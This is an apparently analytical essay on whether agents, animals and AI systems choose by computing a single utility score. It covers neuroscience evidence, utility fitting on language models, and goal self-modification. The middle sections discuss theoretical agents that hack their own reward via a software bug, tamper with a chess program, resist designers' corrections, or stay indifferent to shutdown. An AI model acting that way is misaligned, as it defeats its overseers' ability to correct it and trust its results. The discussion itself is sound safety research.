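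Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. Spurrett (2014) explains in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* that a slug laying eggs releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. A biologist could describe this behavior by giving the slug's own eggs a lower score than other food, even though nothing in the slug compares one meal with another. A conventional chess program, by contrast, works out possible positions, attaches a number to each, and uses the numbers to pick a move.

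An agent can also compute scores and still make choices that no utility function fits. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) gives the example of two job candidates. Candidate A has a good personality but a weak work ethic, candidate B is the reverse, and people choose each about equally often. If a third candidate who closely resembles A is added, A's share of the choices drops by about half, while B's hardly changes. If each candidate had one fixed score, adding the third could not make B more attractive than A.

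One explanation is that people's attention shifts between the two qualities, and each candidate gains points whenever it falls on a quality where they do well. The first candidate to reach a threshold gets the job. B collects all the points for work ethic, while A and the newcomer split the points for personality. The process uses scores, but each candidate's score depends on who else is on the list.

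### Why an animal might need a single scale

A hungry animal that spots both a predator and a possible mate can't feed, flee and court at once. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, points out that physiologists had no way to compare the strength of different drives, such as those for warmth, food and water, although an animal has to rank them when they conflict. Cabanac proposes that animals compare them by pleasure, which turns Bentham's account of utility into a claim about mechanism. The proposal faces some difficulties, since mountaineers put up with a great deal of pain and, according to Spurrett, most brain scientists who study the matter now think that wanting and liking depend on different processes.

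The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote in 1986 that explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage requires a "common currency" for costs and benefits. This differs from the previous argument because, as Spurrett notes, their currency is fitness, an animal's success in surviving and reproducing. The biologist needs that scale, but the animal may not. Many birds lay close to the number of eggs that would give them the most surviving young over a lifetime, yet there is little reason to think that rewarding or punishing a bird would change the number. Natural selection could have set it without giving the bird any way to compare clutches.

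In experiments that Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover discussed in 1996, rats chose between tasty rewards and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts, and Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain must represent both on a single dimension. This explanation is reasonable, but they inferred it from behaviour, and another mechanism might produce the same behaviour.

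Scores also take less storage than pairwise preferences. With 20 options there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so an agent that stored its preference for each pair would need 190 entries, while 20 scores would record the same preferences. But a ranked list also has only 20 entries. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it can build the list by sorting, without using scores. It compares each new option with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the half where the option belongs, and so on. Sorting 20 options this way takes at most 69 comparisons.

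The sizes of scores become useful when options are combinations of goods. Suppose an animal chooses among bundles that contain one of ten amounts of food and one of ten amounts of water. That gives 100 bundles and 4,950 pairs to compare. If a bundle's value is the value of its food plus the value of its water, 20 numbers are enough to compare every pair. Separate rankings of the food amounts and the water amounts would not be enough, because they don't show how much food is worth giving up for more water. Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument, and adds that scores are easy to revise. If a food stops being nourishing, the animal can lower that food's score without changing the others.

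This explains why a brain would benefit from scores, but a cruder method might work well enough in the situations an animal actually meets.

### Looking for the scores in the brain

Brain scans seem to offer more direct evidence. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined the results of 13 scanning studies. They found that activity in a small region low in the front of the brain, where the ventromedial prefrontal cortex meets the orbitofrontal cortex, rises with how much a person values a reward. The rewards included money, food, social approval and attractive faces, and the most active spots lay close together across the studies.

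Besides overlap, a common scale requires that the region should be equally active for different rewards that a person finds equally desirable. Levy and Glimcher knew of only two studies that had tested this, one with money and time spent looking at attractive faces, and the other with money and food. The second was their own *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), in which they scanned hungry and thirsty people who were making risky choices between rewards. Both studies found activity that matched the rate at which people traded one reward for the other. But every study in the review used money for at least one reward, so the evidence for a scale that covers all rewards was limited.

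Hayden and Niv argue that these signals may not be values, because anything that influences choice will rise and fall with value, including attention and the vigour of a movement. In an early study of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to a reward B when the alternative was a better reward A, and strongly when it was a worse reward C. Such a neuron seems to reflect the result of a comparison, but under the common-currency theory, the value must exist before the comparison. Other studies found more stable responses, but most neurons in the area show no relation to value.

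They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as a single offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination before. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this. Researchers can also interfere with the region. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports an animal experiment in which switching off the region's inner part left choices unchanged. This counts against the idea that the inner part computes the scores, though a neighbouring part might.

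### Choosing without scores

Hayden and Niv also describe ways to choose that don't require an overall score. Someone looking for an apartment might compare rents first, take the cheaper place if the difference is large enough, and otherwise compare sizes. Such rules, called heuristics, reproduce many observed choices, including the Allais pattern. They also fit laboratory studies in which people looked up one feature for every option before moving to the next, instead of assessing the options one at a time.

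Such a rule can even produce a cycle. Suppose the apartments are:

| | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 40 m² |
| B | $950 | 50 m² |
| C | $1,000 | 60 m² |

Suppose a renter chooses the bigger of two apartments unless their rents differ by more than $75, in which case she chooses the cheaper one. Apartment B is bigger than A, C is bigger than B, and the rents in each pair are within $75, so she prefers B to A and C to B. But she prefers A to C, because A is $100 cheaper. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function describes her choices, and she never computes an overall value for an apartment.

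Sripada replies that people must select a heuristic before using it, and that they seem to learn which ones are worth the time and effort in which situations. In a series of experiments, a model that learned the value of each strategy explained people's selections better than simpler models did. This is evidence that brains compute some values, but they are values for methods of choosing, and the renter still has no score for each apartment.

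Some programs learn how strongly to favour each action without estimating what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A program of this type may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then choose one of the two best actions, but its weights wouldn't show that the second action yields twice as much juice as the first.

People sometimes behave as though they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. Later, given a choice between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair, which could lose but never win. They seem to have learned which option to favour within each pair. They might instead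 have scored each option against the average of its pair, but those scores would not be on a common scale either.

Sripada points out that even a program that stores only weights adjusts them according to its total payoff, which combines rewards of every kind, so there is a common scale while the program learns. After learning, though, the program can act without using a score. The common-currency view then explains how the agent came to choose well, but not how it makes each choice.

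### Several drives at once

An animal's body has to keep its temperature, water, salt and energy within bounds. A single score can measure how far the animal is from its ideal state overall, and it can give water more weight when the animal is thirsty. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that having several drives is not a problem in itself, but they argue that the difficulty arises when a drive sets a limit that the animal must respect.

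Suppose a forager must keep its daily risk of death at or below 1%. A day in the open brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk, and a day in the burrow brings neither food nor risk. If the forager tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to go out, it gets 5 units on average at an average risk of 1%. The coin toss is its best policy, because going out every day breaks the limit and staying in brings no food. An agent that maximises an expected score can't prefer the toss to both options, because it values the toss halfway between them. We could subtract 5 units of food for each percentage point of risk, but then all three policies score 0 and the forager has no reason to prefer the toss.

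This is the same conflict with independence that came up for agents that maximise one total while keeping another within a limit. If animals have such preferences, no expected-utility score describes them, whatever happens in their brains, but it isn't clear that they do. A forager that checked its limit again after the coin sent it outside would find a 2% risk and go back to its burrow. A single score that drops steeply as the animal nears a lethal state would also keep it safe most of the time.

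Hamidi and Deacon also object to completeness. They argue that evolution produces organisms suited to different ways of life, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that no fact determines which is better. This seems right, but it compares one organism with another, and a grasshopper choosing between two leaves might still be able to rank them. The simulations they cite are more relevant because they concern what happens inside agents. In these simulations, agents built from several competing "selves", each with its own drive, did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single combined payoff. An agent may therefore do well without merging its drives into one score.

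### Scores fitted to language models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and also look at the numbers inside it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders, then worked out how often the model picked each outcome. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on those that would be most informative, mainly pairs whose estimated scores were close.

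They then fitted scores to the answers. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility is not a fixed number but varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the result is Φ(1), so the model should pick the first about 84% of the time. The gaps between scores therefore come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, and not from its choices between lotteries.

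The answers became more consistent as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if a model decided every pair by tossing a coin. The fitted scores also predicted the answers more accurately for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues then added lotteries to the list. As models became more capable, a lottery's score came closer to the average score of its prizes, so the gaps between scores behaved increasingly like those of a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

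Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. But completeness allows ties, so decisiveness is a different property. An even split in a model's answers could mean that it ranks the two outcomes equally or that it has no ranking between them. A small-improvement test, such as adding ten dollars to one outcome, could help tell which.

A more serious concern is that even the most capable models sometimes picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. In pairs where they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. In support, they show that the scores fit much better after averaging the answers over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. This is good evidence that such outcomes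 are close together on the scale. But the model's answer to any single question still depends on the order, so the scores describe its average answers better than its individual ones.

Changes in wording mattered less. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the scores stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options or put pages of software code before the question. But a correlation across a whole list can hide reversals between items ranked close together. The list included a gift of ten dollars and a devastating asteroid impact, and a model that always ranks the gift above the impact could still reverse its ranking of a kayak and a horse.

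The models also didn't always act on the scores. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum to save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the option with the highest score. The largest models did so just over 60% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and since consistency rose with capability, later models may be more consistent.

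The evidence so far concerns how well scores describe a model's choices. To look for scores inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it read a single outcome, and trained a simple formula to predict the outcome's score from that activity. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. Because the model had read only one outcome, the information could not have come from a comparison, unlike the neuron's response, which depended on the alternative.

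But information can be present without affecting the choice. The activity might reflect how pleasant or important a description sounds, which would predict the score even if the model chose its answer in some other way. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to alter that part of its activity and check that its choices change to match. Without such a test, the study supports the claim that scores describe the models' average choices, but it doesn't show that the models choose by computing them.

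## Would an agent trade its goal for one with a higher score?

An agent that chooses by computing scores might also be able to rewrite the function that produces them. It then has to compare the goals it could adopt, as well as the outcomes it could achieve. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If it keeps this goal, it will make 10 paperclips. If it switches to counting stones, it will make no paperclips but will count 1,000 stones, scoring 1,000 by its new goal.

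Whether the agent switches goals depends on which goal it uses to judge the two futures. If it judges both by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 10 and switching scores 0, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each future by the goal it would have then, keeping its present goal scores 10 and switching scores 1,000, so it switches.

But the case for switching depends on the units. If we score stones in thousands, the agent's preferences about stones stay the same, but switching scores 1 and keeping the current goal scores 10, so the agent keeps its goal. The zero and unit of each goal's scores are arbitrary, so we can get either answer by choosing them. An agent that judges by its present goal keeps that goal whatever units we choose.

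### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can change their goals at every step. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will have from the next step on. Every utility function gives a payoff from 0 to 1 at each step, and the agent adds up the payoffs with a discount factor γ. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

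- A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have after that step.
- An ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function, and assumes that it will keep to its present policy whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores every step by its present utility function, but it predicts that it will act on whatever function it switches to.

In symbols, let *h*ₖ be the history up to step *k* and *u*ₖ the utility function the agent has at step *k*. At the first step, the hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

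*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

while the other two maximise the expected value of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

but predict different histories.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 at every step by making paperclips. It could switch to a function that gives a payoff of 1 whatever happens, and it would then stop making paperclips. The values of the two choices are:

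| | Keep the goal | Switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 5 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant agent | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic agent | 5 | 0.5 | keeps the goal |

The realistic agent gives switching a value of 0.5 because it still makes paperclips during the step in which it switches.

Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). In their example, a chess program rewarded for legal moves and wins discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can set its own utility to 1 forever. It then has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep receiving the new score, or it might be indifferent to being shut down.

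This result depends on every utility function having the same limits. If utility had no upper limit, the hedonistic agent would have no best function to switch to, because it could always choose another that gave twice as much utility. The range from 0 to 1 provides the common unit that the comparison of paperclips and stones lacked, but this range is part of the model and does not follow from the agent's preferences.

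An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may change itself by accident. A Mars rover that ignores how its actions affect its own computer might damage the computer by driving into a rock. Everitt and colleagues expect this problem in agents whose designers treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

For realistic agents, they prove that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. Because the model gives every observation some chance of occurring, this policy has a lower expected score than the present one, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

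The realistic chess program would therefore not use the bug to change its utility function. But it might still tamper with the chessboard program to receive a high reward without winning, because its original utility function scores outcomes by the reward it receives. Keeping a goal is also a drawback if the goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' corrections, and that if the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

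### The argument for keeping a goal

Everitt and colleagues gave a precise version of an argument that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument covers only final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will often change its other goals as it learns better ways to reach the final ones.

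*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, describes a stronger version of the argument, in which an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it predicts will change the function. This claim has exceptions, because an agent can sometimes best achieve its goal by changing it. Suppose the paperclip agent's owners will switch it off today unless it starts to care about their welfare too. If it makes the change, it will spend some of its time on their welfare and produce only 6 paperclips. By its present goal, changing scores 6 and refusing scores 0.

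Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine such cases for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to score higher by its current function. Usually, the agent must also care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its function. Changing the function can then be part of the best plan, because others respond to the function itself. If they responded only to behaviour, the agent could apparently adopt the better behaviour and keep its function.

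Changing its goal can help the agent make a credible promise. Suppose Alice will give the agent enough wire for 10 paperclips if it later gives her enough for 3. Once she has delivered the wire, the agent would make more paperclips by keeping all of it. Alice foresees this and delivers nothing. If the agent adds a large penalty for breaking promises to its utility function, and Alice can see that it has, she delivers the wire and the agent makes 7 extra paperclips. A similar change could make a threat credible or discourage blackmail.

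Miller and colleagues also describe a stranger case, in which the agent expects to meet enemies. It publicly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of increasing the total number of paperclips.

But honesty doesn't always benefit an agent. In another example, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the agent can't lie, it will tell the attacker when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing and only raids the surrounding fields. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, its average loss is 5 if it can't lie and 2 if it can.

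Bostrom adds some exceptions that don't depend on bargaining. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a choice.

An agent can change its goal several times, each time for the better by the goal it has at that point, and still end up with a bad result by its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to each product. Then a powerful third agent, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 5 paperclips and 5 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce no paperclips and 20 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, giving in scores 10 and war scores 5, so both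 agents adopt the third agent's goal, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips.

The agent could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But its ally might then trust it less, because the agent would still be using its original goal to judge which changes it could make.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects Omohundro and Bostrom's argument for keeping a goal. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. But the paper argues that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning its goal, because once it has done so, it no longer needs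 the means to that goal. The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and it doesn't predict that agents will abandon their goals. It claims only that doing so isn't irrational.

Their example is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all that day, as the job requires, but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall.

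A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and knows that it won't be blue unless she keeps the goal. The paper answers that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it won't have when the failure happens. The critic objects that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, regardless of when the failure comes.

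The critic seems right. Suppose a woman wants her children to inherit her house but never signs a will. By the time the children lose the house, she is dead and has no goals, but while she was alive she failed to take the necessary means to that goal. Southan and colleagues could limit their principle to agents that give up the goal, but they would need a separate reason to treat those agents differently.

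Part of the disagreement is about what a goal is. In another example from the discussion, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A commenter argued that if Ronya is trying to minimise the number of times she turns down cake, she can see on Monday that abandoning the goal will lead to one refusal and keeping it to none. Southan replied that although she fails by the standard of the goal she abandoned, neither choice makes her fail at a goal she has at the time.

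An agent that ranked histories only by how often it failed at a goal it had at the time would have a reason to abandon any goal it might fail at. If Ronya has a 10% chance of failing at a goal on Tuesday, she can expect 0.1 failures if she keeps the goal until then and none if she abandons it first. A commenter suggested that this argument restates Everitt and colleagues' theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan denied this, because the paper doesn't claim that agents will change their goals. But an agent that counted failures this way would often behave like a hedonistic one.

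The wide-scope view, a common account of means-rationality, gives the paper some support. On this view, an agent should not at once intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and fail to intend that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that an agent can escape this conflict by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief. Some philosophers think these three responses should not be treated alike. Even if the wide-scope view is right, Marian is in conflict from when she decides not to press the button until the goal disappears, so dropping the goal later doesn't show that she was coherent in between.

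Andreou (2023) examines the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian might be irrational over the two days as a whole, even if Southan and colleagues are right about each moment.

None of this changes the choice for an agent that ranks whole histories by its present goal. If Marian ranks a blue wall above an unpainted one, regardless of what she will want tomorrow, she presses the button. The paper does show that Omohundro and Bostrom need to assume that an agent ranks histories this way, and that having a final goal doesn't guarantee that it will. Southan also accepts that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons, for example if their designers build them to care about things the way humans do.

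### Choosing a goal for the pleasure it brings

We need a common unit to compare the scores of two goals. One possibility is felt happiness, since people sometimes take up a goal because they expect to enjoy having it. Suppose a retired teacher is deciding between chess and gardening, and will come to care about whichever she takes up. She can compare how much she would enjoy each way of life without having to compare a win at chess with a good crop of beans.

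Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe an advantage of hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. A hedonist can compare two people's lives by how similar their brain states are, whereas two separate preference orderings have no obvious common basis for comparison. The same would apply when comparing one person's life before and after a change of goals.

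But if the teacher chooses between the hobbies purely for pleasure, pleasure is her final goal, and she keeps it. Taking up chess is a means to pleasure, though a risky one. She may have to care about winning for its own sake to enjoy the game, and that goal may later keep her playing even when chess makes her miserable.

Felt happiness gives an agent a reason to switch goals only if the agent has feelings and already cares about them. If the paperclip agent would enjoy counting stones but cares only about paperclips, it still chooses between 10 and 0. We would also have to measure its feelings on the same scale before and after the switch. Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness as a pleasant surprise wouldn't help, because an agent that knows its world expects no happiness on average from either goal.

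In the LessWrong discussion, Southan distinguishes well-being from means-rationality. If the last human on Earth gives up the goal of having consistent values and her life gets worse as a result, she has made a mistake about her own good, but on his view she hasn't been means-irrational. An AI without well-being couldn't make that mistake, so it wouldn't have this reason to keep a goal.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

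Another approach is to rescale the utility functions. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord examine ways to do this for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She scores each option under each theory, weights the scores by how likely she thinks each theory is to be right, and adds them up. The sum is meaningful only if the scores share a unit. The same rescaling methods apply to any set of utility functions.

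The zero-one rule gives the worst option a score of 0 and the best a score of 1 under every function, so all the functions have the same range. Variance normalisation makes their variances equal instead, for example by dividing the scores from each function by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The two methods can recommend different options. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to paperclips and stones and has four plans:

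| Plan | Paperclips | Stones | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| B | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

If the scores for each goal are scaled to have equal ranges, 10 paperclips count as much as 1,000 stones, so the agent chooses plan B for its extra paperclip. If they are scaled to have equal variances, it chooses plan A. Two plans do well on stones but only one does well on paperclips, so the paperclip scores have a smaller standard deviation relative to their range. Dividing each goal's scores by their standard deviation therefore gives 10 paperclips more weight than 1,000 stones.

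Neither method depends on the original units, so counting stones in thousands instead of singly doesn't change the totals. But both methods require us to decide which options to include. For the zero-one rule, we need to know the best and worst options, even if they are very unlikely. If we use variances, we also need to know how much weight each option should have when we calculate the spread.

Stuart Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that copying an option can change the result. Suppose we list plan A twice, perhaps because the agent could write it down in blue or black ink. With equal variances, plan A now scores about 2.11 and plan B about 2.25, so the agent switches to plan B. Copying doesn't affect the zero-one rule, because the best and worst scores stay the same. We could avoid the problem by splitting one plan's weight between the two copies, but first we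 would have to decide which differences between plans are irrelevant.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer equal variances because they think this gives each theory an "equal say". They define this idea precisely in two ways, and show that variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions in both, while the zero-one rule follows in only one. They rescale across all the decisions the agent might face, because rescaling separately for each decision can produce cycles. When there are only two options, every function that isn't indifferent has the same gap between them after rescaling. Combining three equally weighted functions then amounts to a majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as preferring whichever option wins on two of three criteria.

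A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving a dollar the same value under every utility function. This is closer to the choices people make, but it works badly for goals that money hardly affects. It can also reduce a goal's funding to nothing. If each extra dollar does more for a goal when less money goes to it, the agent has to lower that goal's weight to make a dollar's value equal again. It then spends even less on the goal, and the cycle can repeat.

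All of these methods assume that the agent should give some weight to each goal on a list, so the result depends on which goals are listed. If the list contains both making paperclips and preventing them, with equal weights, the two cancel out under either equal ranges or equal variances. An agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to put stones on the list.

Rescaling is also better suited to finding a compromise between goals than to choosing which goal to have. Under the zero-one rule, every goal scores 1 if the agent carries out the best plan for it. If the best an agent could do is make 10 paperclips with the paperclip goal or count 1,000 stones with the stone goal, the two options would tie.

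### A preference about which goal to have

The agent might instead have preferences about its own goals. We can include its goal in each outcome and ask it to rank "wants paperclips and makes 10" against "wants stones and counts 1,000". If it also ranks lotteries over such outcomes, we can use the von Neumann–Morgenstern method to score them on one scale. Suppose keeping its goal scores 10 if it makes 10 paperclips and 0 if it makes none. If the agent is indifferent between switching for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of the first outcome and a 70% chance of the second, switching scores 3, so it would rather keep its goal and make 10 paperclips. If it cared more about becoming a stone counter, switching could score 20, and it would switch.

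The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea in 1953 to compare the well-being of different people. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. We can also ask each of them whether they would rather be Makena, with her tastes, eating meat, or Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Greaves and Lederman think such extended preferences make sense, but they argue that a theory of well-being based on these preferences must either conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, leave most comparisons between people unsettled, or have other unattractive consequences.

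They also reject Harsanyi's claim that fully informed and rational people would all have the same extended preferences. An agent's ranking of goals may likewise change when its goal does. The paperclip agent may rank keeping its goal higher before the switch, then be glad afterwards that it changed. If it acts on its current ranking, we need only that ranking to predict whether it will switch. That ranking still comes from its present preferences, which now cover the goals it has as well as the paperclips it makes. If it cares about its goals only for the paperclips they produce, keeping its goal still scores 10 and switching still scores 0.

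## What does an agent pursue if its payoffs are not added up?

Everitt and colleagues' agents add up their payoffs over time, so a later payoff gives them a reason to act now. Only some agents that don't add up their payoffs lack this reason, because "non-cumulative" can mean two different things.

### Two meanings of "non-cumulative"

A myopic agent, such as one with a discount factor of 0, chooses whatever gives the highest payoff at the current step, even if a large loss follows.

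An agent can also score its whole history by something other than a sum, such as its highest, lowest or last payoff. This agent may care a great deal about the future. Suppose an agent can choose among three plans and knows what each will pay:

| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Lowest | Highest | Last | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
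| R | 9, 3, 1, 1 | 14 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

An agent that adds up its payoffs chooses P, and so does one that goes by the lowest payoff. An agent that goes by the highest or the last payoff chooses Q. A myopic agent looks only at the first payoff and chooses R. The two agents that choose Q wait longest for their reward, although neither adds up its payoffs.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the best of three paths depends on whether the agent ranks them by total, average or highest payoff. The paper concludes that designers can change what an agent does by changing how it combines its payoffs, without changing the payoffs themselves.

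A myopic agent ranks whole histories by the current step's payoff alone, so its ranking can change from one step to the next. Suppose two actions both give a payoff of 5 now, but one leads to a payoff of 0 at the next step and the other to 100. The agent is indifferent between them, although one step later it will prefer the 100. An agent that scores whole histories uses the same score at every step, so it chooses the action that leads to the better history.

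### How each rule affects later choices

If an agent's score is the highest payoff it has received, then after receiving a 10 it is indifferent between 9, 0 and −1,000 at the next step, because only a payoff above 10 would improve its score. It would therefore choose a 1% chance of 11 and a 99% chance of −1,000 over a certain 9.

An agent that ranks histories by their lowest payoff tries to avoid a low payoff at any step. But once it has received a payoff of 1, it gains nothing from getting 100 instead of 1 at the next step. It would also end its history early if it could, because another step can lower its score but never raise it. An agent that ranks histories by their highest payoff never gains by stopping, because another step can't lower its score.

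The average gives the same ranking as the sum if all histories have the same length, but the two can differ if the agent can decide when to stop. After the first payoff in plan R, the average is 9, and taking the other three payoffs would reduce it to 3.5. An agent that maximizes the average would stop there, while one that maximizes the sum would continue and collect 5 more.

An agent that cares only about its last payoff will accept any earlier payoffs, however bad, to make the last one better. But to do this it has to know when the end will come. If there is the same chance of ending at each step, whatever the agent does, its expected last payoff is proportional to a discounted sum of its payoffs, so it makes the same choices as an agent that discounts.

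Some tasks fail if any stage fails. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scores such a task by multiplying the payoffs of its stages, which are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The product is 1 only if every stage succeeds, so its expected value is the probability of completing the task without a failure. After one failure, the product is 0 whatever the agent does next, so the agent has no reason to do the remaining stages well, as it would if the payoffs were added.

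### Goals to reach once

Some goals need to be reached only once. For such a goal, each moment in a history has a payoff of 1 if the goal holds and 0 otherwise, and the history's score is its highest payoff. If a runner's goal is to finish one marathon in under three hours, doing it again doesn't raise the score. She may stop running or continue, because the goal ranks all histories that contain a success equally.

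We can make an agent stop by adding a cost for effort. Koenig, Muise and Sanner's *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* describes a common approach in automated planning, in which the planner looks for the plan most likely to reach the goal. If some plans are certain to reach it, the planner chooses the one of these with the lowest expected cost.

But an agent may never be certain that it has succeeded. Suppose an agent has to get a message to someone who can't reply, and each copy it sends has an independent 90% chance of arriving. The probability of success is 90% with one copy, 99% with two, and 99.9% with three. If the agent cares only about this probability, it always has a reason to send another copy. Now suppose success adds 1 to the agent's utility and each copy sent subtracts 0.005. The third copy is worth sending because it raises the probability of success by 0.009. The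 fourth would raise it by only 0.0009, so the agent stops after three. A once-only goal therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will stop, unless the agent can be sure of success or further effort lowers its utility.

Other goals concern the order or timing of events. Koenig and colleagues give the example of serving every customer within five time units of a request. To tell whether it is meeting this goal, the agent needs to know how long each customer has waited, so it has to keep a record of part of the past.

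### Why sums make planning easier

If an agent adds up its payoffs, the ones it has already received don't affect what it should do next. They add the same amount to every possible future. The agent can therefore give each state a value, which is the most it can expect to collect from there on, however it got there. When each action has a known result, the value of a state *s* is

V(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γV(*s*′)]

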